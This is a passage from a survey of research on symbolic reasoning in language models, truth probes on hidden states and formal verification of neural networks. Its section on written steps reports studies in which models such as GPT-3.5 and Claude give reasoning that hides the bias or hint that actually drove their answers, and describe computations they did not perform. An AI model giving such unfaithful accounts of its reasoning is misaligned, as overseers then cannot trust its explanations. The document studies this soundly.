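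These experiments concern how a network represents its input, and McCoy and colleagues do not claim to know how it produces the vectors or what later layers do with them. The researchers chose the fillers and roles themselves, for narrow tasks that a short conventional program could do perfectly. A successful formula contains everything the network needs but may contain more, so it doesn't prove that the network uses exactly those roles. The tests also did not involve stored facts such as Curie's birthplace. Zhang and McCoy found that the formula captured more than 90 per cent of the variation in the vectors of models built to represent whole sentences, but they report only that it captured more than 60 per cent for ordinary language models.

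A regular representation does not make a network's behaviour systematic. In 2020, Kim and Linzen found that networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop regular representations only for combinations that appear in their training data. If so, Fodor and Pylyshyn's original complaint would still apply to other combinations.

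### Variables in the attention heads

A symbol system also needs rules that apply to variables, whatever their values. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 70B for such rules, using a test that psychologists had used on seven-month-old infants. The prompt contains examples of a pattern made of random words, such as "lamp river lamp" and "seven cloud seven", followed by "green table". The pattern is ABA, so the correct next word is "green". With the pattern ABB, it would be "table". The words are unrelated, so associations between them don't help. Llama completed 95 per cent of the patterns correctly.

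The researchers traced the answer to three groups of attention heads:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, compare the words within an example and mark the last one as an A or a B.
- Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, use the marks from the examples to predict whether an A or a B comes next.
- Retrieval heads, in the later layers, look up which word is the A or the B in the unfinished example and output it.

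The main evidence comes from pairs of prompts in which the same word has a different role in the pattern. The final "lamp" is an A in "lamp river lamp" but a B in "river lamp lamp". Copying the output of the early or middle heads from one prompt into the other pushed the model towards the answer for the other pattern, although the word at that position had not changed. When the researchers switched off the most important heads in any one group, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off the less important heads instead, it reached zero only after nearly all of them were off.

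The variables are not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the early and middle heads also carried some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why language models sometimes reason better about some subjects than others when the logic is the same, as people also do.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the same patterns to find out why such heads develop. They measured how often swapping the internal mark for A with the mark for B changed the answer accordingly. In one set of experiments, they varied how many words appeared only as an A or only as a B during training. The swap worked 98 per cent of the time when no words were restricted in this way and almost never when all of them were, although the networks in the second case still answered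 nearly every ordinary test question correctly. Those networks could answer by memorizing which words were As, so a good score on familiar material does not show whether a network has learned the rule.

More varied training made the swap work more often. With 100 words, it worked 5 per cent of the time with two patterns and 95 per cent with ten. The design of the network mattered much less, and even one without attention learned to respond to the swap. These small networks had only the first of Llama's three groups of heads and applied the pattern differently, so the results may not apply to the complete mechanism in a large model.

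### The same problem with new numbers

Critics of language models usually study the models' answers rather than their vectors. A rule for solving a word problem should work whatever the names and numbers are, so changing these tests whether a model is following such a rule. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 primary-school problems from a popular test, GSM8K, into templates and generated 50 versions of each. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions, often by more than one standard deviation. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did, and adding conditions to a problem lowered them even more. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

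The drop was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models Mirzadeh and colleagues tested. They also emphasised how much scores varied between sets of questions. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, scored about 15 points higher on the best of the 50 sets than on the worst. But a model with a fixed 85 per cent chance of solving each question would show a gap of about 16 points through luck alone.

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the main test on 20 of the open models, using statistics that account for the dependence among the 50 versions of each question. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had said, so some of the drop may reflect harder arithmetic. Five of the eight showed no significant change under any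 of four other prompt formats.

In the most striking part of the 2024 study, which this reanalysis did not cover, the researchers added an irrelevant remark to each problem. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. Such remarks lowered every model's accuracy, by over 65 per cent in the worst case, and most models did not improve when shown worked examples of the same problem without the remark. Schoolchildren make similar mistakes, because the numbers in school problems are nearly always needed, but a solver that worked from the meaning of the problem would still count the five small kiwis.

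Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati used a stricter test in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). They gave models 600 problems about stacking blocks, then the same problems with the actions renamed to verbs such as "attack" and "feast". The two versions are identical to a program that works by shape alone, as Harnad's definition requires. The best ordinary language model solved 62.6 per cent of the original problems, and none solved even 5 per cent of the renamed ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons in writing before it answers, solved 97.8 per cent of the originals and 52.8 per cent of the renamed ones. In 2025, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found GPT-5 about as good as an established planning program on ordinary problems. Renaming still lowered its score, though by less than researchers had reported for earlier models, so the trend is towards the behaviour of a symbol system.

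### Long calculations and long puzzles

Even a solver with the right method may fail if it has to apply the method many times. If each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then all n steps are correct with probability pⁿ. A solver that is 99.9 per cent accurate per step completes a thousand steps without error only about 37 per cent of the time.

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested language models on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimization problem. They represented each problem as a graph whose nodes are the intermediate results. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3 on worked solutions, it did very well on problems of the sizes it had seen and failed on larger ones. Whole pieces of a problem's graph had appeared in the training data much more often when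 the model's answer was right than when it was wrong, as Mirzadeh and colleagues also note. Dziri and colleagues concluded that models match pieces of familiar calculations instead of learning the general procedure.

That account is fair for those models, but it does not show what a transformer can learn. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained the smallest GPT-2 on multiplication with written steps and gradually removed them. The model could then multiply two nine-digit numbers without writing out the steps, with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

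The best-known criticism of models that reason in writing is *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025). They tested models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Written reasoning helped with medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero for all the models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Near that point, the models also began to write less, although they had room for more. Including the method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt did not help much. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but no more than five in a puzzle about crossing a river, which suggests that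 familiarity mattered as well as length.

Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which lists an Anthropic model as co-author. He correctly pointed out that the larger river puzzles have no solution, because six or more pairs of travellers cannot cross in a boat for three under the rules, and that the study had counted these as failures. He also argued that the models ran out of space for their answers, and that several could write a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. The argument about space is weaker, since ten disks take 1,023 moves, or perhaps 10,000 tokens, and the models were allowed 64,000. Writing a program for the Tower of Hanoi is also a standard textbook exercise, so it doesn't show that a model can work out the method itself.

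Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They asked a small OpenAI model for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among several answers. Without voting, a model would have to make fewer than one mistake in 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of success. The voting made the result reliable, but a conventional program of a few lines can also solve the puzzle reliably.

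### What one pass through the layers can compute

Some of these failures have a mathematical explanation. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs the same number of successive operations before each new token, however long the problem is. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, provided that the precision of the model's numbers grows only slowly with the length of the input. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, where each layer can be wider for longer inputs and each component checks whether enough of its inputs are switched on.

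For example, suppose five different cups stand in a row and someone rearranges them according to a written list, one rearrangement per line. Following the list line by line takes as many steps as there are lines. Combining neighbouring lines in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, takes only ten rounds for 1,024 lines. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, and most experts believe that no fixed number is enough for every list. If they are right, for any given transformer there are lists too long for it to follow in one pass.

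Written steps remove this limit. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so the next pass can start from the result of the last one. If the model writes down the order of the cups after every line, each pass has only one rearrangement to work out. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. In their experiments, shallow transformers learned to combine such rearrangements only when they could write intermediate steps. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that with enough steps, a transformer can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The transformer may need to write an enormous number of tokens.

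These theorems concern what a model could compute with some setting of its weights, whether or not training would find that setting. They also concern inputs of unlimited length, so they cannot explain why a model fails on a short one. Multiplication is in TC⁰, so the limit is not the reason GPT-4 has trouble multiplying three-digit numbers.

Written reasoning also helps with short problems, such as counting the letters in a word, which is awkward for a model that receives tokens instead of letters. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models got 80.3 per cent of such questions right without reasoning and 99.3 per cent with extensive reasoning. Two of the models, both versions of Claude, made no mistakes in either condition. The test used only five questions, each repeated 100 times per model.

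### Do the written steps show the computation?

Even when a model writes a valid argument before giving its answer, the argument may not be what produced the answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and an early Claude multiple-choice questions, preceded by examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models tended to choose (A) even when it was wrong, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36 per cent. Their written reasoning argued for (A) on other grounds and hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

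Models trained to reason in writing are somewhat better at disclosing what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to the questions and selected the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

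In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared a model's explanation of its arithmetic with its internal computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the total and the other working out the last digit. When they asked it how it had got 95, it described the textbook method of adding the units and carrying the one.

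A model's written steps can affect its answer. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, which often changed the answer on some tasks and rarely on others. A model can add 36 and 59 in one pass, so its explanation can be wrong without affecting the sum, but to follow a long list of rearrangements it needs its intermediate results. Even then, the text may not mean what it appears to mean. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained small transformers to use a row of meaningless dots to solve problems that the models could not solve without the dots.

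The validity of a written proof doesn't depend on how the model came up with it, which is why machine-checked mathematics can rely on language models for proofs. But reading a model's written steps is not enough to learn why it gave an answer.

### No module, no structure or no guarantee

Critics who say that language models lack symbolic reasoning may mean that the design has no built-in component for handling symbols, that nothing symbolic develops in training, or that the model cannot reliably follow rules. The evidence is different for each claim.

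A transformer has no built-in part for storing variables or applying rules of inference. Gary Marcus argued in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that a mind needs operations on variables, and he has long doubted that standard networks would learn them from examples. Yang and colleagues think their results count against the view that such operations have to be innate, but support the older view that abstract reasoning depends on them. On this reading, Marcus was right that reasoning requires these operations but too pessimistic about whether networks could learn them. However, the training text came from people who already used symbols, and a language model needs far more of it than a child does.

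Language models do develop something symbolic for the tasks in these experiments. GPT-OSS responds to edits of subjects, objects and numbers much as a symbolic program would, and Llama 3 70B uses something close to variables. Neither fully meets Harnad's definition, because the particular words still affect the result. Boleda (2025) argues in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* that models move between nearly discrete and fuzzy processing as the task requires, and that much of their grammar is nearly discrete. This account fits the evidence better than either side of the 1988 debate.

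The claim that there is no guarantee of a correct answer has the strongest support. GPT-OSS got only 76 per cent of the syllogisms right when it answered immediately, whereas a program that applied the rules of the syllogism would get them all right. Subbarao Kambhampati describes what language models do as "approximate retrieval" and recommends using them to propose plans and a separate program to check each one. The evidence from inside the models makes his description look too simple, but his recommendation does not depend on that description. Even a model that solves 97.8 per cent of the block problems gives a wrong plan about once in 45 attempts, and its output does not reliably show which plans are wrong.

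Defenders of the models often reply that people make such mistakes too, and nobody concludes that people can't reason. This is a good answer to Mirzadeh and colleagues, because they define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal, which an unreliable reasoner can do. But it doesn't satisfy someone who needs the rule followed every time. Marcus has made this point about the Tower of Hanoi, arguing that people built computers to do long, tedious calculations that they could not trust themselves to do.

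## Can a model's internal states show whether a statement is true?

A language model's hidden vectors might reliably show which of its statements are false, even though its output does not. If a model can correctly label a statement true or false, its vectors must contain some information about truth just before it answers. Researchers have therefore looked in these vectors for a feature that separates true statements from false ones. A reliable feature would let people check a model's facts one at a time without decoding the weights.

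### Building a truth probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden vectors. The simplest kind of truth probe takes four steps:

1. Collect statements that people have labelled true or false, such as "The city of Warsaw is in Poland".
2. Run the model on each one and save its hidden vector at one layer, usually at the final full stop.
3. Average the vectors of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is the probe's direction, θ.
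4. To score a new statement, multiply its vector by θ, number by number, and add up the products. If the total is above a threshold, the probe classifies the statement as true.

Here is an invented example with vectors of two numbers:

```
label    statement               vector    score
true     Warsaw is in Poland     (3, 1)      7
true     Paris is in France      (2, 3)      7
false    Warsaw is in France     (1, 2)      4
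false    Paris is in Poland      (0, 0)      0

average of the true statements     (2.5, 2)
average of the false statements    (0.5, 1)
direction θ                        (2, 1)
threshold, halfway between         4.5
```

If the vector for "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" is (2, 2), its score is 6 and the probe classifies it as true. If the vector for "Marie Curie was born in Paris" is (1, 1), its score is 3 and the probe classifies it as false.

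The direction picks up whatever separated the two groups in training, which need not be truth. Suppose the vectors mainly record whether two places belong together. "Warsaw is not in France" might then have nearly the same vector as "Warsaw is in France" and get a score of about 4, although the first statement is true.

Other features can also interfere if their directions overlap with θ. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, reduce this interference with

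> p = σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x)

where x is the hidden vector and Σ records how the vectors vary among statements with the same label. Σ has much the same purpose as the matrix C in ROME. The function σ turns the score into a number between 0 and 1.

### The search for a truth direction

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) made the idea well known. Burns and colleagues worried that a model trained to imitate people would repeat their mistakes, and that one trained on human ratings could make mistakes the raters missed. Their method uses no labels. It searches for a direction in the model's internal states that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one, since exactly one of them is true. Across six models and ten sets of questions, its answers were on average 4 per cent more accurate than the models' own. The method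 remained accurate even when the prompt led the models to give wrong answers.

But many other features satisfy the same rule. A probe could give a probability of 1 to every statement about a city and 0 to its negation, and do the opposite for all other subjects. The two probabilities would always add up to one, but they would not depend on whether the statement was true. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that arbitrary features can pass the test in this way, and describes experiments in which such methods found another prominent feature instead of knowledge.

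Training probes on labelled statements doesn't remove the problem. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained this way, and found that they failed on statements containing the word "not". In a summary of the work, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, they call whether models can have beliefs largely an empirical question, and point out that a system may need to track the truth to achieve other goals.

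Marks and Tegmark tried to answer the objection with simpler and more varied statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. They also negated the statements about cities and Spanish words, which let them separate truth from probability. In the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, the correlation between truth and probability was 0.85 for the statements about cities and −0.63 for their negated versions. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model's most probable country is still France.

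To find out which vectors matter, they gave a smaller Llama 2 model the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true. They then replaced the model's hidden vectors, one at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Replacing the vectors at the end of the statement shifted the answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", so the model was using information stored there. Probes trained on one set of statements also worked on others, and shifting vectors along the probe's direction could make a model treat false statements as true.

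Larger models seemed to have a more general truth direction. In the 13-billion-parameter version, true and false statements separated along opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, but in the 70-billion-parameter version they separated along the same direction for both.

A probe can also succeed because a statement's wording indicates whether it is true. If a statement of the form "x is larger than y" begins with "ninety-five", it is probably true, whatever y is. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested this by training classifiers only on short sequences of letters and words from Marks and Tegmark's statements. These classifiers were 97 to 99 per cent accurate on the two sets about numbers, so a probe's success on those sets is very weak evidence that the model's internal states represent truth. On most of the other sets, the classifiers did about as well as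 guessing.

Wording could not explain the transfer from one subject to another. When Garg trained the text classifiers on the statements about numbers and tested them on Spanish translations, they were right 49 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for the published probes. The results were similar for probes trained on cities and tested on negated translations. These results are good evidence that the probes had detected something in the model related to truth, at least for simple statements about facts the model had learned.

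### Facts to recall and facts to work out

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) investigated when such probes stop working. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect probe gives 1, and a probe that always scores the false statement higher gives 0.

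In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect from layer 4 of 32. But between layers 4 and 10, its score on negated statements was close to 0, because it classified nearly all the true ones as false and vice versa. Levinstein and Herrmann had reported this failure. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe classified both kinds of statement well. Earlier researchers had usually examined only one layer, so some of their disagreements may come from examining different layers.

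The probes did much worse on statements that required reasoning. One task used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Probes trained on simple city statements did poorly on this task, which requires counting but no new facts. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The vectors therefore contained some information about whether the longer statements were true, but along a different direction from the one learned on the shorter lists.

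Results for arithmetic were similar. Probes could separate true from false for sums like 37 + 15 = 52, but the vectors for true and false calculations became increasingly mixed when there were two or three operations. Even putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement turned the probe's direction by almost 90 degrees.

The four models in these tests had only about 2 to 9 billion parameters, and Marks and Tegmark's results suggest that larger ones may do better. Poulis and colleagues point out that their harder statements were longer, and that their linear probes would miss information stored in a more complicated form. Still, models of this size probably don't have a single direction that marks truth for every kind of statement.

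### Familiar mistakes

Those probes judged statements supplied by researchers. Users usually want to know whether the model's own answer is right, and researchers can probe the vectors that produce the answer for signs of this. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that these vectors mainly show whether the model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether the answer is true.

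They distinguished two kinds of error. A model with no information about Brenda Johnston may answer "Portland" when asked for her birthplace. A model may also say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, which is wrong but closely associated with him. To sort a model's errors, they blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the output changed. If the output changed more than it did on average for correct answers, they classified the error as associated with the subject.

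Llama 3 8B answered 3,506 of 12,293 prompts correctly and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 other errors. Probes separated the other errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, but separated associated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.69. That is better than guessing, so the vectors contain a little information about which associations are wrong, but too little to rely on.

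This matters most for well-known subjects. Associated errors made up only 1 per cent of answers about the least popular subjects, but 14 per cent of answers about the most popular, where they were nearly a third of all errors. If a model says that Marie Curie was born in Paris, where she worked, its internal states may be almost the same as for a correct answer. Training the model to decline to answer has the same weakness. After Cheang and colleagues trained it on errors that were not associated with the subject, it declined in 82 per cent of new cases of that kind, but in only 28 per cent of cases that had led to associated errors. It also declined 29.5 per cent of questions that it had previously answered correctly.

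Vectors in the later layers seem to reflect the answer a model is about to give, right or wrong. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, asked four open models 2,256 questions about places, people and films. For each answer, such as "Argentina", he averaged the vectors from all the questions the model had answered that way. In the later layers, the average nearest to a new question's vector matched the model's answer 86 to 94 per cent of the time, but matched the true answer only 61 to 75 per cent, even when he grouped the vectors by true answer before averaging them.

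When Llama 3.1 8B answered a question wrongly, its internal states sometimes still contained traces of the right answer. Rana gave the model four options for each question it had got wrong, and it chose correctly in at least three of four orderings for 60 per cent of them, compared with about 5 per cent expected from guessing. In these cases, the average vector for the right answer was often already among the nearest to the question's vector, but checking this requires knowing the right answer first.

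### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find individual directions in Google's Gemma 2 models that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Some directions became active for players, films, cities or songs that the model could recall facts about, and others for ones it could not. Amplifying the "unknown" direction made the model decline questions about subjects it knew, while amplifying the "known" direction made it invent details about subjects it didn't know.

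*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how such features affect the answers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of features that leads the model to decline to answer is active by default. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name activates other features that suppress this group, and the model answers "basketball". With the invented name Michael Batkin, the group stays active and the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

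The same thing can happen without interference if the model recognises a name but has little information about the person. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The researchers think his name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, and the model then guessed.

These features help with Brenda Johnston but not with Obama. The model has many facts about Obama, so the "known" features should be active whether it answers "Honolulu" or "Chicago".

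### Asking the model to judge

A simpler method is to ask the model whether a statement is true. The model's answers sometimes disagree with the probes, and earlier work found that the probes tend to be more accurate. Some researchers took this to mean that models "lie". *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) identified three ways the two can disagree. In one of them, the model's output is uncertain and the probe often gives a better estimate. A disagreement is therefore weak evidence that the model is hiding something.

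Models can also judge some statements that they cannot reliably produce. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. All eight learned to recognise the right answer before they could give it. When training continued on unrelated facts, they could still recognise the answer for longer than they could give it. Recognition is easier because it needs only a yes or no, whereas giving the answer means choosing the right words from the whole vocabulary.

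They found the same gap when they tested GPT 5.4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on the scores of basketball games from 2013. It gave the right score half of the time, but accepted 80 per cent of correct scores and rejected 88 per cent of wrong ones. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a result, Alice is right, and the model judges each claim separately. It would accept only Alice's claim in 70 per cent of cases, only Bob's in 2.4 per cent, both in about 10 per cent and neither in 17.6 per cent. These figures come from multiplying the success rates for each judgement, so they assume that the two judgements are independent.

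Judgement had its own weakness when facts changed. After Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. The training text never stated that the old answer had become false, whereas overwriting a triple in a database removes the old one. GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 showed a milder form of this weakness with weekly music charts. They were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held the same position a week earlier or later.

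Asking a second model helps less than one might expect. On questions about share prices, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each right more than 90 per cent of the time, but they were both wrong on the same question more than twice as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

### Tarski's theorem and the perfect probe

Better models and probes might fix these failures, but Abel Jansma argues in *Truth is not a direction* that they cannot fix one kind of failure, because of a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski about the limits of defining truth.

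The theorem concerns the formal language of arithmetic. One can give every sentence in that language a number, and so write formulas about sentences as formulas about their numbers. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) gives the usual statement, that no formula True(x) in the language satisfies

> True(⌜φ⌝) holds if and only if φ is true

for every sentence φ, where ⌜φ⌝ is the sentence's number. The proof starts by supposing that there is such a formula. Using a method of Gödel's, one can then construct a sentence L that is true exactly when True(⌜L⌝) does not hold. If True(⌜L⌝) holds, L is false, and if it doesn't hold, L is true. The formula gives the wrong result for L in both cases, so it cannot be correct for every sentence.

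Jansma applies this to probes with the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." A real probe always gives this sentence some score. If the score counts as "false", the sentence is true, and if it counts as "true", the sentence is false. Every probe therefore gets this sentence wrong, however good the model is and whether or not the probe is linear.

He also tried it on a small probe for the model Qwen3.5 4B. The probe classified 94 per cent of 36 ordinary test sentences correctly, and its only mistakes were about arithmetic, such as "five times seven is thirty-five". It correctly scored the self-referential sentence "This sentence is written in English", but its scores for sentences about its own score followed no sensible pattern.

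Allowing degrees of truth does not solve the problem. "This sentence is not true" could consistently have a score of 0.5, halfway between false and true. But "This sentence has a truth score less than 0.5" is false if its score is 0.5 or more and true if its score is lower, so it cannot consistently have any score.

The argument rules out only a probe that is right about every sentence in a language that can describe the probe. It still allows one that is right about every birthplace, or about every sentence that doesn't mention the probe's own verdicts. *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) explains that defining truth for a language requires a strictly richer language. Likewise, anyone who can see the probe's score from outside can easily tell whether Jansma's sentence is true. Tarski limited his definition of truth to formal languages and, according to *On Tarski's Undefinability Theorem* (2010),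 doubted that anyone could properly define it for a language like English.

The limit also applies to human fact-checkers, who have the same trouble with the sentence "You will judge this sentence to be false". The limit also implies that no computer program can correctly judge every statement of arithmetic, because arithmetic can describe what any program does. But the probes that Poulis and colleagues tested failed on calculations with only two or three operations. Tarski's theorem does not explain those failures, or why a model might give Paris as Curie's birthplace.

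### How much a score is worth

Even for ordinary statements, a probe's usefulness depends on what kinds of error the model makes. Suppose that 80 out of 100 answers are true, and that a probe accepts 90 per cent of the true ones and 10 per cent of the false ones, which is roughly consistent with an AUROC of 0.9. It accepts 72 true answers and two false ones, so about 97 per cent of the accepted answers are true. If the errors are of the Obama and Chicago kind, the probe might accept 60 per cent of the false answers. It would then accept 72 true answers and 12 false ones, so only 86 per cent of the accepted answers would be true, not much better than the 80 per cent without a probe.

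These percentages also apply only to statements like the ones in the test, which people had to label using another source. The probe's score is evidence about Marie Curie's birthplace only because the probe was usually right about other statements that people had already checked. A formal proof that the vector (2, 2) scores above the threshold would not establish where she was born, just as a proof that a triple is in a database would not establish that the triple is true.

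## What can be formally proved about a language model, and what about its facts cannot?

A probe's success rate comes from a sample, whereas a formal proof can cover every input in a set. For a neural network N, a set X of permitted inputs and a property P, the task is to prove that

> for every x in X, the output N(x) has property P

or else to find a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output lacks the property.

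Language models fit this pattern, with prompts as inputs and token scores as outputs. If X is a list of 1,000 ways of asking where Marie Curie was born, and P is the property that "Warsaw" gets the highest score, running the model on all 1,000 prompts shows whether P holds for every prompt in X. But GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens, so proving anything about all of them requires reasoning about many inputs at once.

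### Bounds on two neurons

Most verification tools do this by calculating with ranges of numbers. Take an invented network with one input, x, and two neurons. Each neuron uses the function that turns negative numbers into zero, called ReLU:

> a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = a + b

Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and we want to prove that the output y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method, called interval bounds, works out the lowest and highest possible value at each step:

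```
                 x in [−1, 1]    x in [−1, 0]    x in [0, 1]
a = max(0, x)       [0, 1]          [0, 0]          [0, 1]
b = max(0, −x)      [0, 1]          [0, 1]          [0, 0]
y = a + b           [0, 2]          [0, 1]          [0, 1]
```

The first column gives an upper bound of 2, which is too high to prove the property. The interval method treats a and b as independent, but they can never both be 1, so the real maximum is 1. The other two columns split the inputs at zero. In each half, one neuron is always off, so the bound falls to 1. Together, the two halves prove the property for all the infinitely many values of x.

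The true output never lies outside the bounds, so a proof based on them is valid. But a failure to prove the property doesn't show that it is false. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that such methods can make "stupid mistakes" when their bounds are too loose, but says they work well in practice.

### Reluplex and the number of cases

Splitting gives an exact answer, but a network with n ReLU neurons may need 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

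*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to avoid most of the splitting. Its program searches for a counterexample, which in the example above would be an x between −1 and 1 with y above 1.5. The program writes the network as a set of linear equations and treats each ReLU as an extra condition that can be violated temporarily. It then repairs the violations one at a time using the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear equations and inequalities. It splits a neuron into its "on" and "off" cases only when the repairs stop helping. If every case ends in a contradiction, there is no counterexample and the property is proved.

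Reluplex was tested on 45 neural networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, takes in measurements such as the speed and course of two aircraft, and recommends either a turn or no turn. Reluplex proved, for example, that one network always outputs "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier tools had handled only networks with 10 to 20 neurons in a single layer.

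Katz and colleagues also showed that the problem is NP-complete, even for simple properties. A counterexample is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most experts believe that none exists. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems that help explain why. Each problem converts a logical formula with up to 100 true-or-false variables into a ReLU network. Some input gives the network a certain output if and only if some choice of values makes the formula true. A method that worked quickly for all ReLU networks would therefore also solve all such formulas quickly, and computer scientists have sought a way to do that for half a century.

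NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Four of the 13 tools in the competition solved all 100 of these problems.

### What the tools can handle in 2026

The competition also included 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks. When researchers first studied these questions, some took days and some never finished. In July 2026, three tools answered all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per question. In 47 cases the answer was a counterexample, so the networks lack some of the properties people wanted them to have.

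The winner, α,β-CROWN, runs on a graphics processor, calculates much tighter bounds than plain intervals give, and splits cases where it has to. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, slightly more than the smallest GPT-2 has. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for VGG-16, each of which is that certain small changes to the pixels of one picture leave its classification the same.

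The same tool settled only 123 of 200 questions about two small vision transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters each, so the number of parameters is not the main obstacle. These models had two or three layers, and their designers had replaced the usual rescaling step with one that is easier to verify. Attention is hard to bound because it multiplies numbers that depend on the input by each other, whereas VGG-16 mostly multiplies them by fixed weights. The score would probably be higher on a random selection of questions, because the proposers had removed the easy ones.

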